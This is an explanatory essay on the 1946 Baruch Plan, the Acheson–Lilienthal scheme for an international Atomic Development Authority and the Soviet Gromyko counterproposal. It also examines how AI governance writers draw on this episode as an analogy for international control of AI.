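# The Baruch Plan and the postwar window for international atomic control as a model for AI governance

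## What happened between Hiroshima and the end of 1946, and why do AI writers return to it?

The Baruch Plan was the official American proposal for putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had served presidents since the First World War, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. People in the 1940s called the general idea international control, meaning that binding international rules or an international body would replace unrestricted national programmes. The Soviet Union refused the plan, the talks were a formality by early 1947, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

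Writers on AI governance often return to these months. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) looked for lessons in the episode for AI and other new technologies. They stress how rare it was for great powers to seriously discuss how to avoid an arms race, and for influential people inside the only state with the bomb to consider giving up its monopoly.

### Bomb material and the veto

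An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. In a bomb the chain reaction runs away in an instant; in a reactor it runs slowly enough to give steady heat. Few materials can sustain it, and the two that matter most are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. (The numbers mark isotopes, versions of an element that differ only in their count of neutrons.)

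The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Neither material comes ready to use. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Raising that share, called enrichment, is difficult and expensive because the isotopes behave almost identically. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by exposing uranium to neutrons, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from highly radioactive spent fuel. Getting the material is the main obstacle for a state that wants a bomb, which is why the planners of 1946 cared so much about mines and factories.

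Both routes to a bomb can also produce electricity, which is a problem for any treaty. A typical power reactor today runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, and a plant that makes this fuel can be rearranged to make weapons-grade uranium at 90 percent. A reactor that produces heat also produces plutonium. No atomic power station existed in 1946, but many people expected cheap atomic electricity, and a simple ban on the whole technology had little appeal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the State Department study of March 1946, called peaceful and military development "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. It gives the example of a treaty that lets a country run a reactor for power but forbids it to put the plutonium in a bomb. The country then has bomb material the whole time, and only its promise and some inspectors keep it from building a weapon.

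The UN Security Council has primary responsibility for peace, and five states have permanent seats on it: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the United Nations' *Voting System*, a negative vote, or veto, from any one of the five defeats any decision that isn't procedural. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain. If a permanent member broke an atomic treaty and the Council had to decide on the punishment, the violator could veto it.

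### From Bohr's warning to the December vote

The idea of international control is older than the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged each of them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations before an arms race started. They refused, and in their note of 19 September, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they kept the project, which the British code-named "tube alloys", in the utmost secrecy and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

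In the same month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the most senior figures in American wartime science, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. According to the US Department of Energy, they wanted scientific information to be exchanged freely under an international organisation that could enter every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world.

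The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, then dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Concern about the bomb, once limited to a few scientists and officials, was now widespread, and by the end of the year American scientists had formed several groups to campaign for international control.

Governments also moved quickly. On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman read reporters a statement he had signed with Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada. In this Agreed Declaration (Truman Library, 1945), the three leaders accepted that no adequate military defence against the new weapons was possible and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same. They would withhold industrial know-how, because it served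 both military and civilian purposes, until "effective enforceable safeguards" existed. They asked for a UN commission that would work in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. They also admitted that no system of safeguards could, by itself, stop a nation bent on aggression from making bombs.

Bush had meanwhile drafted a fuller scheme in stages, ending with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky turned it into official policy with one large change, which allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

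Secretary of State James Byrnes took the proposal to a conference of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow that month. The Soviet side had put atomic energy last on a long agenda but then, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, surprised Byrnes by agreeing to the commission. It asked for one amendment, that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. Byrnes accepted on 23 December that the commission would report to the Council, as the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) show. This was a significant concession because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, whereas the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members leaned towards the United States.

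The UN Atomic Energy Commission came into being on 24 January 1946, when the new General Assembly passed its first resolution by 47 votes to none. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946) gave a seat to every state on the Security Council and to Canada, which made twelve members. The UN General Assembly asked them for proposals on four subjects:

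- the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations;
- control of atomic energy, to the extent needed to keep its use peaceful;
- the removal of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals;
- safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that complied from states that cheated.

The commission could recommend measures but could not compel any state to adopt them, as the American delegation itself pointed out. In the day's debate, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Dix-septième séance plénière* (1946), Byrnes told the delegates that no nation had a monopoly on science. He said the wartime allies had entered the atomic race to save civilisation, and that the same race, if uncontrolled, might destroy it.

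The United States still had to decide what to propose. Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee passed it to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer guided them on the science. Their work, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, went to Byrnes on 17 March 1946. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all dangerous atomic activities worldwide. On the same day, Truman asked Baruch to lead the negotiations. Baruch kept most of the report but added punishments that no country could veto, and presented the result in June. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's account, neither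 side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months.

On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report that closely followed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Some later accounts give 31 December or place the vote in the Security Council, but a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening confirms the date and that the vote took place in the commission.) Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan in the next day's *New York Herald Tribune* and described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. This understated the disagreement, because the Australian cable also mentions the Soviet objection that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons had to come first, a position Gromyko had held since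 June. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Debate continued into 1948 without result.

### The plot that AI writers take from 1946

In general terms, the story is that a demonstration of a new technology shocks the world, and the leading state can then offer to put the technology under common control. The chance soon closes, because rivals catch up or the alarm fades. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, had something like this in mind when asking in an interview with Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?"

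The dates give the first step some support. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's idea and treated him as a security risk. Fourteen months later their successors publicly asked the United Nations to work out a system of control. Hiroshima came in between, but so did the end of the war, the founding of the United Nations and a change of leader in both countries. Oppenheimer and the other consultants noted that the bomb had appeared just as people were turning to ways of preventing war.

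Zaidi and Dafoe name two conditions that let radical proposals get a serious hearing: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. A striking AI demonstration might meet the first condition at a time when the second is absent. They also warn that the postwar effort is a single case. One large shock could have changed how it turned out, and they think the decisions made during it are better evidence than the outcome.

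*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works whose main subject is AI risk or governance and that draw explicitly on the nuclear case. Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using nuclear terms such as "arms control" together with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists of the works selected. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI. The 43 works cover the early years of a transformative technology (where the Baruch Plan mostly comes up), security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

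Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy has three uses that do not require AI and the bomb to be closely alike. Hatz is responding to the standard complaint about this literature, which is that AI is nothing like a bomb because it is a general-purpose technology, much of it is software, and private companies play a leading part in developing it.

Some researchers borrow concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dares attack because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, no state dares make a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the AI systems it depends on. Others look for lessons, including which nuclear policies would *not* work for AI, and they read the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The third use is to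 widen the range of policies people will consider. Since sober officials once proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium mines, an international monopoly over AI hardware is at least discussable.

This is a fair defence of studying the history, but not of predicting that a first AI demonstration would open a window for global control. A borrowed concept can be useful in a very different setting, but a forecast drawn from 1946 is only as good as the likeness between the two cases. The number of works is weak evidence that the nuclear comparison holds, because Hatz selected for people who thought it worth working through, so the count measures interest in it.

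The likeness depends on three questions about AI, and the answers could easily differ. One is whether a lead in AI would give one state an advantage comparable to the atomic monopoly, which it could bargain with or offer to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a state can reliably strike back after an attack. They could see no such limit for AI, and its absence might make the leader stronger but also less willing to share.

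Another question is whether rival governments would be alarmed by the same AI danger at the same time. In 1945 anyone could grasp what the bomb had done to two cities, but AI may do nothing so visible before governments have to decide.

The last question is whether an authority could control AI by holding something physical, as the Atomic Development Authority would have held uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear technology because the private sector leads its development, the knowledge is already widespread, and nuclear supply chains looked easier to control without disrupting industry. Even favourable answers to all three questions would not make a treaty likely. In 1946 the United States had a nuclear monopoly, a frightened public and a detailed technical scheme, and it still did not get an agreement.

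## How was the Acheson–Lilienthal plan meant to work?

Five consultants devised the technical scheme, and they had no plan when they first met on 23 January 1946. Besides Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, they were Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, senior executives at a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. They visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. In their report, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled that they had at first meant only to set out alternatives and recommend none. By the end they agreed on the essentials of a single plan, which they offered as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build".

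### Why inspectors would not be enough

The consultants began, as most people did in 1946, with the idea of a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and a corps of inspectors to enforce it. States would keep their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants and promise to use them only for peaceful purposes. The consultants studied this approach in some detail, with help from a technical committee of the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), and unanimously rejected it.

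Because peaceful and military work overlap, finding a reactor would not show what it was for. Inspectors would have to track nuclear material at every stage from the ore onwards, along every route that could lead to a bomb. The consultants did not think any single checkpoint could be reliable enough on its own.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate that inspecting one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would take 300 people. Inspectors would have to check individuals of every rank as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else would.

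Atomic technology was changing fast, and even 300 inspectors might miss a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. An agency that only inspected would learn of each advance late, possibly from the people trying to deceive it. It would also struggle to hire anyone good enough to catch up, because able physicists do not want to spend their careers inspecting other people's plants. The consultants wrote that the work would offer "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

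The Acheson–Lilienthal report treated national rivalry as the deeper problem. A government that distrusts a neighbour's reactor may start secret work as a precaution, and the neighbour can reason the same way. Inspection might even add to the suspicion. Foreign officials who question a country's engineers are openly doubting its good faith, and sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it. Hiring more inspectors would not solve this, because the trouble comes from states owning the reactors.

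This is a good argument against relying on inspection alone, which is all the consultants claimed, and they still called inspection a vital part of any system. Some members of Acheson's committee nevertheless thought they had played it down too much. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts that James Conant and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, both raised this objection, and that Conant considered it vital for inspectors to have freedom of access. Lilienthal readily made changes, but the report's tone on inspection remained negative.

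### What would the Authority own?

The consultants saw competition over the dangerous steps as the problem, so they wanted to stop states from taking those steps at all. The Atomic Development Authority would be the only lawful operator of anything that led towards a bomb.

Under the plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so an inspector would just have to notice that somebody else's mine existed. If every country could mine uranium for peaceful use, the inspector would have to find out what would become of the ore, perhaps years later and in another place. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an unauthorised mine a "red light", and other governments would not need to wait for proof that anyone was misusing the ore. The same goes for an unauthorised reactor or enrichment plant.

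The idea works only if making a bomb requires a material scarce enough to own. In 1946, newspapers and officials were speculating that atomic energy might soon come from clay or other common materials. The consultants disagreed, because uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, and they saw no sign that further discoveries would change this. They also doubted that anyone could reproduce on Earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun. The United States did set off a fusion explosion in 1952, but a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, so it still requires uranium.

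Thorium, which is slightly more abundant than uranium, cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but a state that already had a fair amount of uranium could use it to make more bomb material. The consultants therefore wanted the Authority to control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped its control.

Controlling the raw materials also seemed feasible. Experts told the consultants that rich deposits of uranium and thorium occur only under very special conditions. Neither metal had much commercial use, so the areas to survey and control looked fairly limited. The consultants expected prospectors to find new deposits, and in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they asked only that the scheme stay valid for "the next decade or two". Even so, Wu points out that uranium was later found in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, so the Authority's surveyors would have had more work than the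 consultants thought.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report limited the Authority's monopoly to dangerous activities, because a complete monopoly would disrupt industry and, over time, cause much of the irritation and deceit expected from inspection. The report classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality, and making the weapon itself. Mining counted as dangerous because it solves the first problem, even though it is a long way from a bomb.

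| Activity | Who could do it under the plan |
|--|--|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | States and private bodies, with no limits on safety grounds |
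| Running small research reactors on specially treated fuel | States and private bodies, under licence |
| Running power reactors on specially treated fuel | States and private bodies, under licence and with some supervision |

For the activities in the first four rows, the Authority would act as an owner. It would buy or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, keep surveying for more, and run the mines and refineries. It would also own and operate plants like the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Washington State site that made plutonium.

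In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants gave a practical reason for the fourth row, which looks odd for a body meant to rid the world of atomic weapons. If someone discovered that another material could fuel a bomb, the Authority had to know first so that it could extend its controls in time. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and an agency that did no research could not tell when to move it. Research would also help with recruitment, since scientists who would never join a police force might join a leading laboratory.

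Elsewhere the Authority would issue licenses and lease nuclear fuel to governments rather than sell it. The lease would give its staff the right to enter buildings where the fuel was used. They would approve the design of a power reactor beforehand to make sure that nobody could easily convert it to producing plutonium. Then they would visit often, mainly to give engineering advice. The consultants expected engineers who came to help to see more than inspectors would.

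Some suspicious sites would fall outside all these arrangements. The consultants suggested that the Authority could take its evidence about these sites to a body such as the International Court. If the evidence satisfied the judges, they could ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. The consultants admitted that the idea left many questions unanswered. An obvious one is what would happen if the government refused.

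### Denaturing

The specially treated fuel in the table is the weakest technical part of the plan. The consultants called the treatment denaturing, a term from the alcohol trade, where producers make industrial alcohol undrinkable with an additive. To denature plutonium or uranium-235, the Authority would mix in another isotope of the same element, which would spoil the material for bombs but leave it usable as reactor fuel. A state could not remove the added isotope by ordinary chemistry and would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

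Without denaturing, every power reactor would contain bomb material, so the Authority would have to run them all. The consultants thought denaturing would let states and companies run about half of the world's atomic power. The Authority's own plants, which made the fuel, would generate the other half. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would take two or three years to turn it into a small number of bombs. It also said that denaturing might not work forever, because new methods could make the treated material usable in bombs.

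Secrecy rules kept the technical facts out of the published text, and some readers thought denaturing made atomic fuel harmless. Groves therefore convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists. The State Department published their statement on 9 April 1946, twelve days after releasing the report, and it now accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Its twelve signers included Oppenheimer and Thomas from the original five.

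The scientists still thought that denaturing would probably help, but said that for some materials it would only make a bomb much less effective. A state without a separation plant would probably need one to three years to build one and treat enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, while a state that already had one would need only some months. The scientists wrote that it would be unwise to count on even a year unless other governments could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

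Denaturing was supposed to make licensed reactors safe with very little supervision. But the delay it offered depended on nobody having a hidden separation plant, and finding hidden plants required the kind of inspection the consultants hoped to minimize.

Denaturing seems to have worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had demonstrated it in practice after 25 years. This seems too harsh on uranium, because ordinary power-reactor fuel today is mostly uranium-238 and can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment. But as Jones (2018) relates in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, the US government acknowledged in 1976 that plutonium from power reactors can be used in weapons, and revealed in 1977 that it had successfully tested such a weapon in 1962. Parts of the nuclear industry still dispute this.

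The Authority's monopoly over mines and production plants did not depend on denaturing. But without a reliable way to denature plutonium, it would have had to run or closely watch many more of the world's power stations. The consultants had drawn their line between safe and dangerous work partly to avoid that.

### What would happen if a state seized a plant?

The Authority's plants would have to be on some country's territory. In 1946 America's plants were all on its own soil, and the consultants acknowledged that other countries' only protection was America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. They wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world under the Authority's charter, so that no country had a clear advantage. Which countries got a production plant would depend on strategic considerations. The host government could choose the site within its borders and would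 take over the electricity as it left the plant.

The consultants did not expect the Authority to hold its plutonium plant by force if the host government sent in soldiers. The UN might have posted a guard there, but the consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that it could be little more than a token.

If a government seized a plant, the Authority would know immediately, because its own staff run the plant. There would be little to argue about, since a government has no lawful reason to take it. With public opinion in mind, the consultants thought it very important that danger signals be "clear, simple, and vivid". Everyone can understand the seizure of a plant, whereas an ambiguous report about missing plutonium might lead to months of debate.

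The government now has a working plant and any stocks on its territory. The Authority would have kept those stocks as small as sound engineering allowed, and denatured or dilute where it could. The consultants estimated that the government would still need "a year or more" to make enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on the outcome of a war.

This is the plan's warning time, the period between a visible violation and the violator's possession of a usable weapon. The estimate is generous because it refers to a militarily important number of weapons, and the first one would come sooner. A government that had secretly prepared a bomb workshop or a separation plant before the seizure could also move faster, though the consultants gave no figure for that case.

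The other governments would use the year to respond. They could act against the violator, alone or together. They could also take over the Authority's plants on their own soil and start making bombs themselves. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says openly that the United States would have time to "prepare for atomic warfare". The seizure would therefore start an arms race in which the violator had only a small lead, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to seize the plants.

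Countries with no plant of their own would benefit much less from this arrangement. The consultants promised an end to insecurity only for "the major powers", and a small state next to the violator would have to hope that one of them came to its aid. The plan also did not oblige anyone to act, a gap Baruch tried to fill with punishments that no country could veto. According to Wu, Acheson and Conant saw the plan mainly as a "warning device", which would help only governments willing and able to act on the warning.

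A state could instead avoid the Authority's plants and try to build a secret programme from the mine upwards. The consultants were not entirely consistent about whether such a programme could be hidden. Barnard and colleagues argue at one point that the effort is so large, and so many of its parts so hard to disguise, that it "should be impossible to hide", but some twenty pages earlier they do not rule out that a state could conceal it. The earlier passage seems the safer judgement because the United States had kept its own programme from the public until Hiroshima, although no international surveyors were then looking for unauthorised mines. Wu adds that the consultants seem to have given little thought to a black market in bomb material, which would let a buyer skip both the mine and the plant.

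### How would the world get there?

In March 1946 the United States had all the atomic bombs and most of the know-how. The first draft contained very little about how to move from there to a working Authority. Wu describes how Acheson's committee pressed the consultants to add stages. Vannevar Bush pointed out that the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible. The consultants agreed that the transition had to be orderly, but they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the proposal. They gave in partly because someone else would otherwise have written the section.

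The Acheson–Lilienthal report firmly fixed only the first step. The Authority would begin by surveying and taking control of the world's raw materials, uranium and thorium, because no later step could succeed without this. At the same time, it could set up laboratories, license small research reactors, and perhaps start recording what the American plants produced.

Information would follow in stages. In the letter that introduces the report, Acheson's committee described at least four:

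1. During the UN talks and the debates in national parliaments, the United States would release enough theory for others to judge whether the plan could work.
2. Once governments had founded the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When it was ready to run production plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
4. Last of all, when it took over research on explosives, it would learn how to build the bomb.

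The committee acknowledged that the first stage might save another country as much as a year in building a bomb, if that country already had the industry, scientists and uranium to build one within five years. It seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could build one that fast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years later.

The consultants believed the United States would lose its monopoly whatever it did. They wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that estimates differed, but that people generally accepted that "during the next five to twenty years the situation will have changed profoundly". Sharing knowledge with the Authority would probably end the monopoly somewhat sooner, but in exchange the United States would get a system that protected it from surprise attack after its lead had gone. The bargain looks better the sooner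 one expects the lead to disappear, and a reader who expected it to last the full twenty years could reasonably have wondered why the country should hurry.

The consultants reassured such readers that the United States would still have atomic plants at every point in the transition, so it would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed halfway. From the start, one of their six tests for any plan had been that its failure must leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure. The same arrangement would look different to the Soviet government, which would have to admit foreign surveyors while the Americans still had their bombs.

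The consultants left the most sensitive items to negotiation: the existing bombs, the stocks of bomb material, the American uranium supplies, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the laboratory at Los Alamos. Acheson's committee noted that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but left the American government to decide when. The consultants argued that the order and timing of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once they had. They therefore left the timetable to diplomats. The Soviet counterproposal in June began with the destruction of the existing bombs, which the consultants had left open.

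## What did Baruch change, and what did the Soviet Union propose instead?

Truman seems to have picked Baruch in March 1946 mainly with Congress in mind. Congress was still arguing over who should run the atomic programme at home, and many members were reluctant to let atomic information out of the country. Baruch was 75, very rich, and trusted by both parties. According to Wu, the administration apparently hoped his reputation would give it more freedom to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing, but only after receiving written assurance that there would be no treaty or disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

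Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because it could reduce him to a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Truman and Byrnes had to reassure him that his own views would count. He chose businessmen for his delegation, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under Baruch, partly to remain free to criticise him.

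Baruch nevertheless kept most of the consultants' technical design. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he proposed an Authority that would run every plant able to make bomb material in dangerous quantities and own their output. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world. States and companies could do safer work under licence. Baruch also repeated the consultants' argument about clear danger signals. His changes concerned punishment, the mines and the American bombs.

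### Punishment without a veto

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance, "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". He listed five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

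Baruch left the penalties themselves to negotiation, though he pointed to the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders as a precedent for punishing individuals. But he insisted to the commission that the veto must not protect a state that had broken its promise not to develop atomic weapons. He stressed that he was asking for this exception only in the atomic field.

Baruch's main argument was about warning time. Another country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but once the Authority had plants in several countries, a state that seized a plant might produce a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch concluded that the Council would have no time for a long debate.

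The consultants had also estimated a year or more, but for making enough weapons to influence a war. Baruch's 12 months was the time needed to make a single bomb, and he conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one. The two estimates are therefore fairly close. The consultants thought a year was long enough for other governments to respond, while Baruch thought it was so short that the response had to be settled beforehand.

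At a meeting with Baruch's team before the speech, Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed the penalties. Wu reports that they thought the idea unworkable in the politics of the time and argued that no plan could offer absolute security. Baruch also consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz liked the idea. Truman sided with Baruch, and the Truman Library's record of his 20 June news conference shows that he endorsed the plan there.

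Under Baruch's plan, no country, including the United States, could have vetoed punishments for atomic violations. This reversed American policy. When the Allies were drafting the UN Charter, the United States had strongly supported the veto because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into action without American consent.

The change might not have achieved much, because the ultimate penalty for a great power was war, and a majority vote in the Council could not make the other great powers fight one. In a memorandum that July, the American delegation itself suggested that the atomic treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. The Charter already lets states defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for the Council, so this definition would have given Baruch much of what he wanted without changing the veto.

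### Mines, companies and the American bombs

The consultants had wanted the Authority to own the world's uranium mines. Searls doubted that anyone could manage all of them, and mining executives sought Baruch out to argue against international ownership. One warned that it would upset wages and be very hard to manage with so many nationalities involved. Hancock pointed out that some mines produce uranium as a by-product of mining other metals, and that a country that depended on such a mine would not hand it over.

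Baruch's solution was the word "dominion". The Authority would bring uranium and thorium under its dominion, and the exact form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. Baruch added that, once control was in place, there should be as little interference as possible with existing "private, corporate and state relationships". The delegation explained in July that the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium that the mines produced, but that national operators could go on mining under its supervision. (Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, has the Authority owning all uranium mining under the Baruch Plan, which is closer to the consultants' scheme.)

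This made the plan easier for mining companies to accept, but it weakened the consultants' simplest safeguard. A national mine would no longer be a violation in itself, so inspectors would have to check that all its ore reached the Authority.

Baruch was more cautious than the consultants about other national activities. He warned that the public had overestimated denaturing, the treatment that was supposed to make reactor fuel useless for bombs, and he insisted that the Authority's staff be able to enter and leave every country freely.

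Baruch was more specific about the bombs than the consultants, who had left the matter open. Once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones under the terms of the treaty. The Authority would then have full information on how to produce atomic energy. The charter would fix the stages, or at least the means of passing from one to the next.

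Baruch gave no dates and did not explain who would judge whether the system was working. Truman was blunter that July, writing to Baruch in a letter Wu quotes that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

### The Gromyko Plan

Gromyko replied on 19 June with a three-page draft treaty, which the UN published as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). He later read its terms into the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Member states would promise never to use atomic weapons and to ban making or storing them. They would destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and pass laws to punish violators severely within six months.

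Only the United States had atomic bombs, so the three-month deadline for destroying them applied to it alone. The draft did not require the Soviet Union to admit any inspectors in return.

Gromyko also made some provision for control. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations cabled home that evening that he had proposed two committees. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would study ways to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy, including policing production and a system of sanctions. He left the details to the committees, and one historian whom Wu cites concluded that his proposals "really constituted no plan at all".

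Gromyko told a committee in July that the Security Council should also act against violators, with sanctions if necessary, according to a report of 31 July in the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He said some critics had misread the Soviet Union as wanting each government to punish only its own violators. But he insisted on keeping the rule that the five permanent members must agree, so the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions against itself.

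| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|--|--|--|--|
| Ownership | The Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants and owns their product; it has "dominion" over ores, but national and private mining can continue | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Limited, and mostly part of the Authority's other work | Also tied to the Authority's work, with guaranteed access to every country | None in the draft treaty; a committee would study methods |
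| Order of steps | Survey and control of raw materials first; most later steps left to negotiation | Control first, in stages fixed by the charter; disarmament afterwards | Ban and disarmament first; control afterwards |
| Enforcement | A warning, after which governments decide for themselves | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | National criminal laws, and Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |
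| Existing bombs | Left to negotiation and the American government | Disposed of once control is in effective operation | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

In the UN Security Council in June 1948, Gromyko gave his longest defense of banning atomic weapons before setting up controls. He argued that governments must first decide what the controls are for, and that their only possible purpose was to enforce a ban. His opponents replied that a state could sign a ban and break it. He answered that this was true of every treaty, and that countries signed treaties anyway.

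Neither argument shows that the ban had to take effect before the controls. Governments could have agreed on both in a single treaty, as the majority of the commission proposed in December 1946. The comparison with other treaties is also weak, because a few hidden bombs would matter far more once the United States had destroyed its own. Gromyko had a better case against the American timetable, under which the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreign surveyors long before it could be sure that the United States would disarm.

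### From June to the December vote

Most of the commission sided with Baruch from the start. On 19 June, before and after Gromyko spoke, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported the American approach. The Canadian delegate endorsed Baruch's position on the veto but, the Australian Delegation reported, suggested that the commission settle what an authority would do before worrying too much about procedure.

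In July, Gromyko told one of the commission's committees that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, and he thought inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty.

The committee then put off further debate and asked a group of scientists whether control was technically possible. At the beginning of October, they reported that they had found no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet scientist called this conclusion hypothetical because nearly all the information came from the United States and was incomplete. The scientists had deliberately left politics out, so their report did not help settle the dispute over the veto or the order of steps.

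Baruch also had a critic in Truman's cabinet, Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace, who had long opposed atomic secrecy. In a letter kept in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Wallace backed Stimson's proposal for a free exchange of atomic science among the United Nations and told Truman that no substantial scientific secret was stopping other countries from making bombs.

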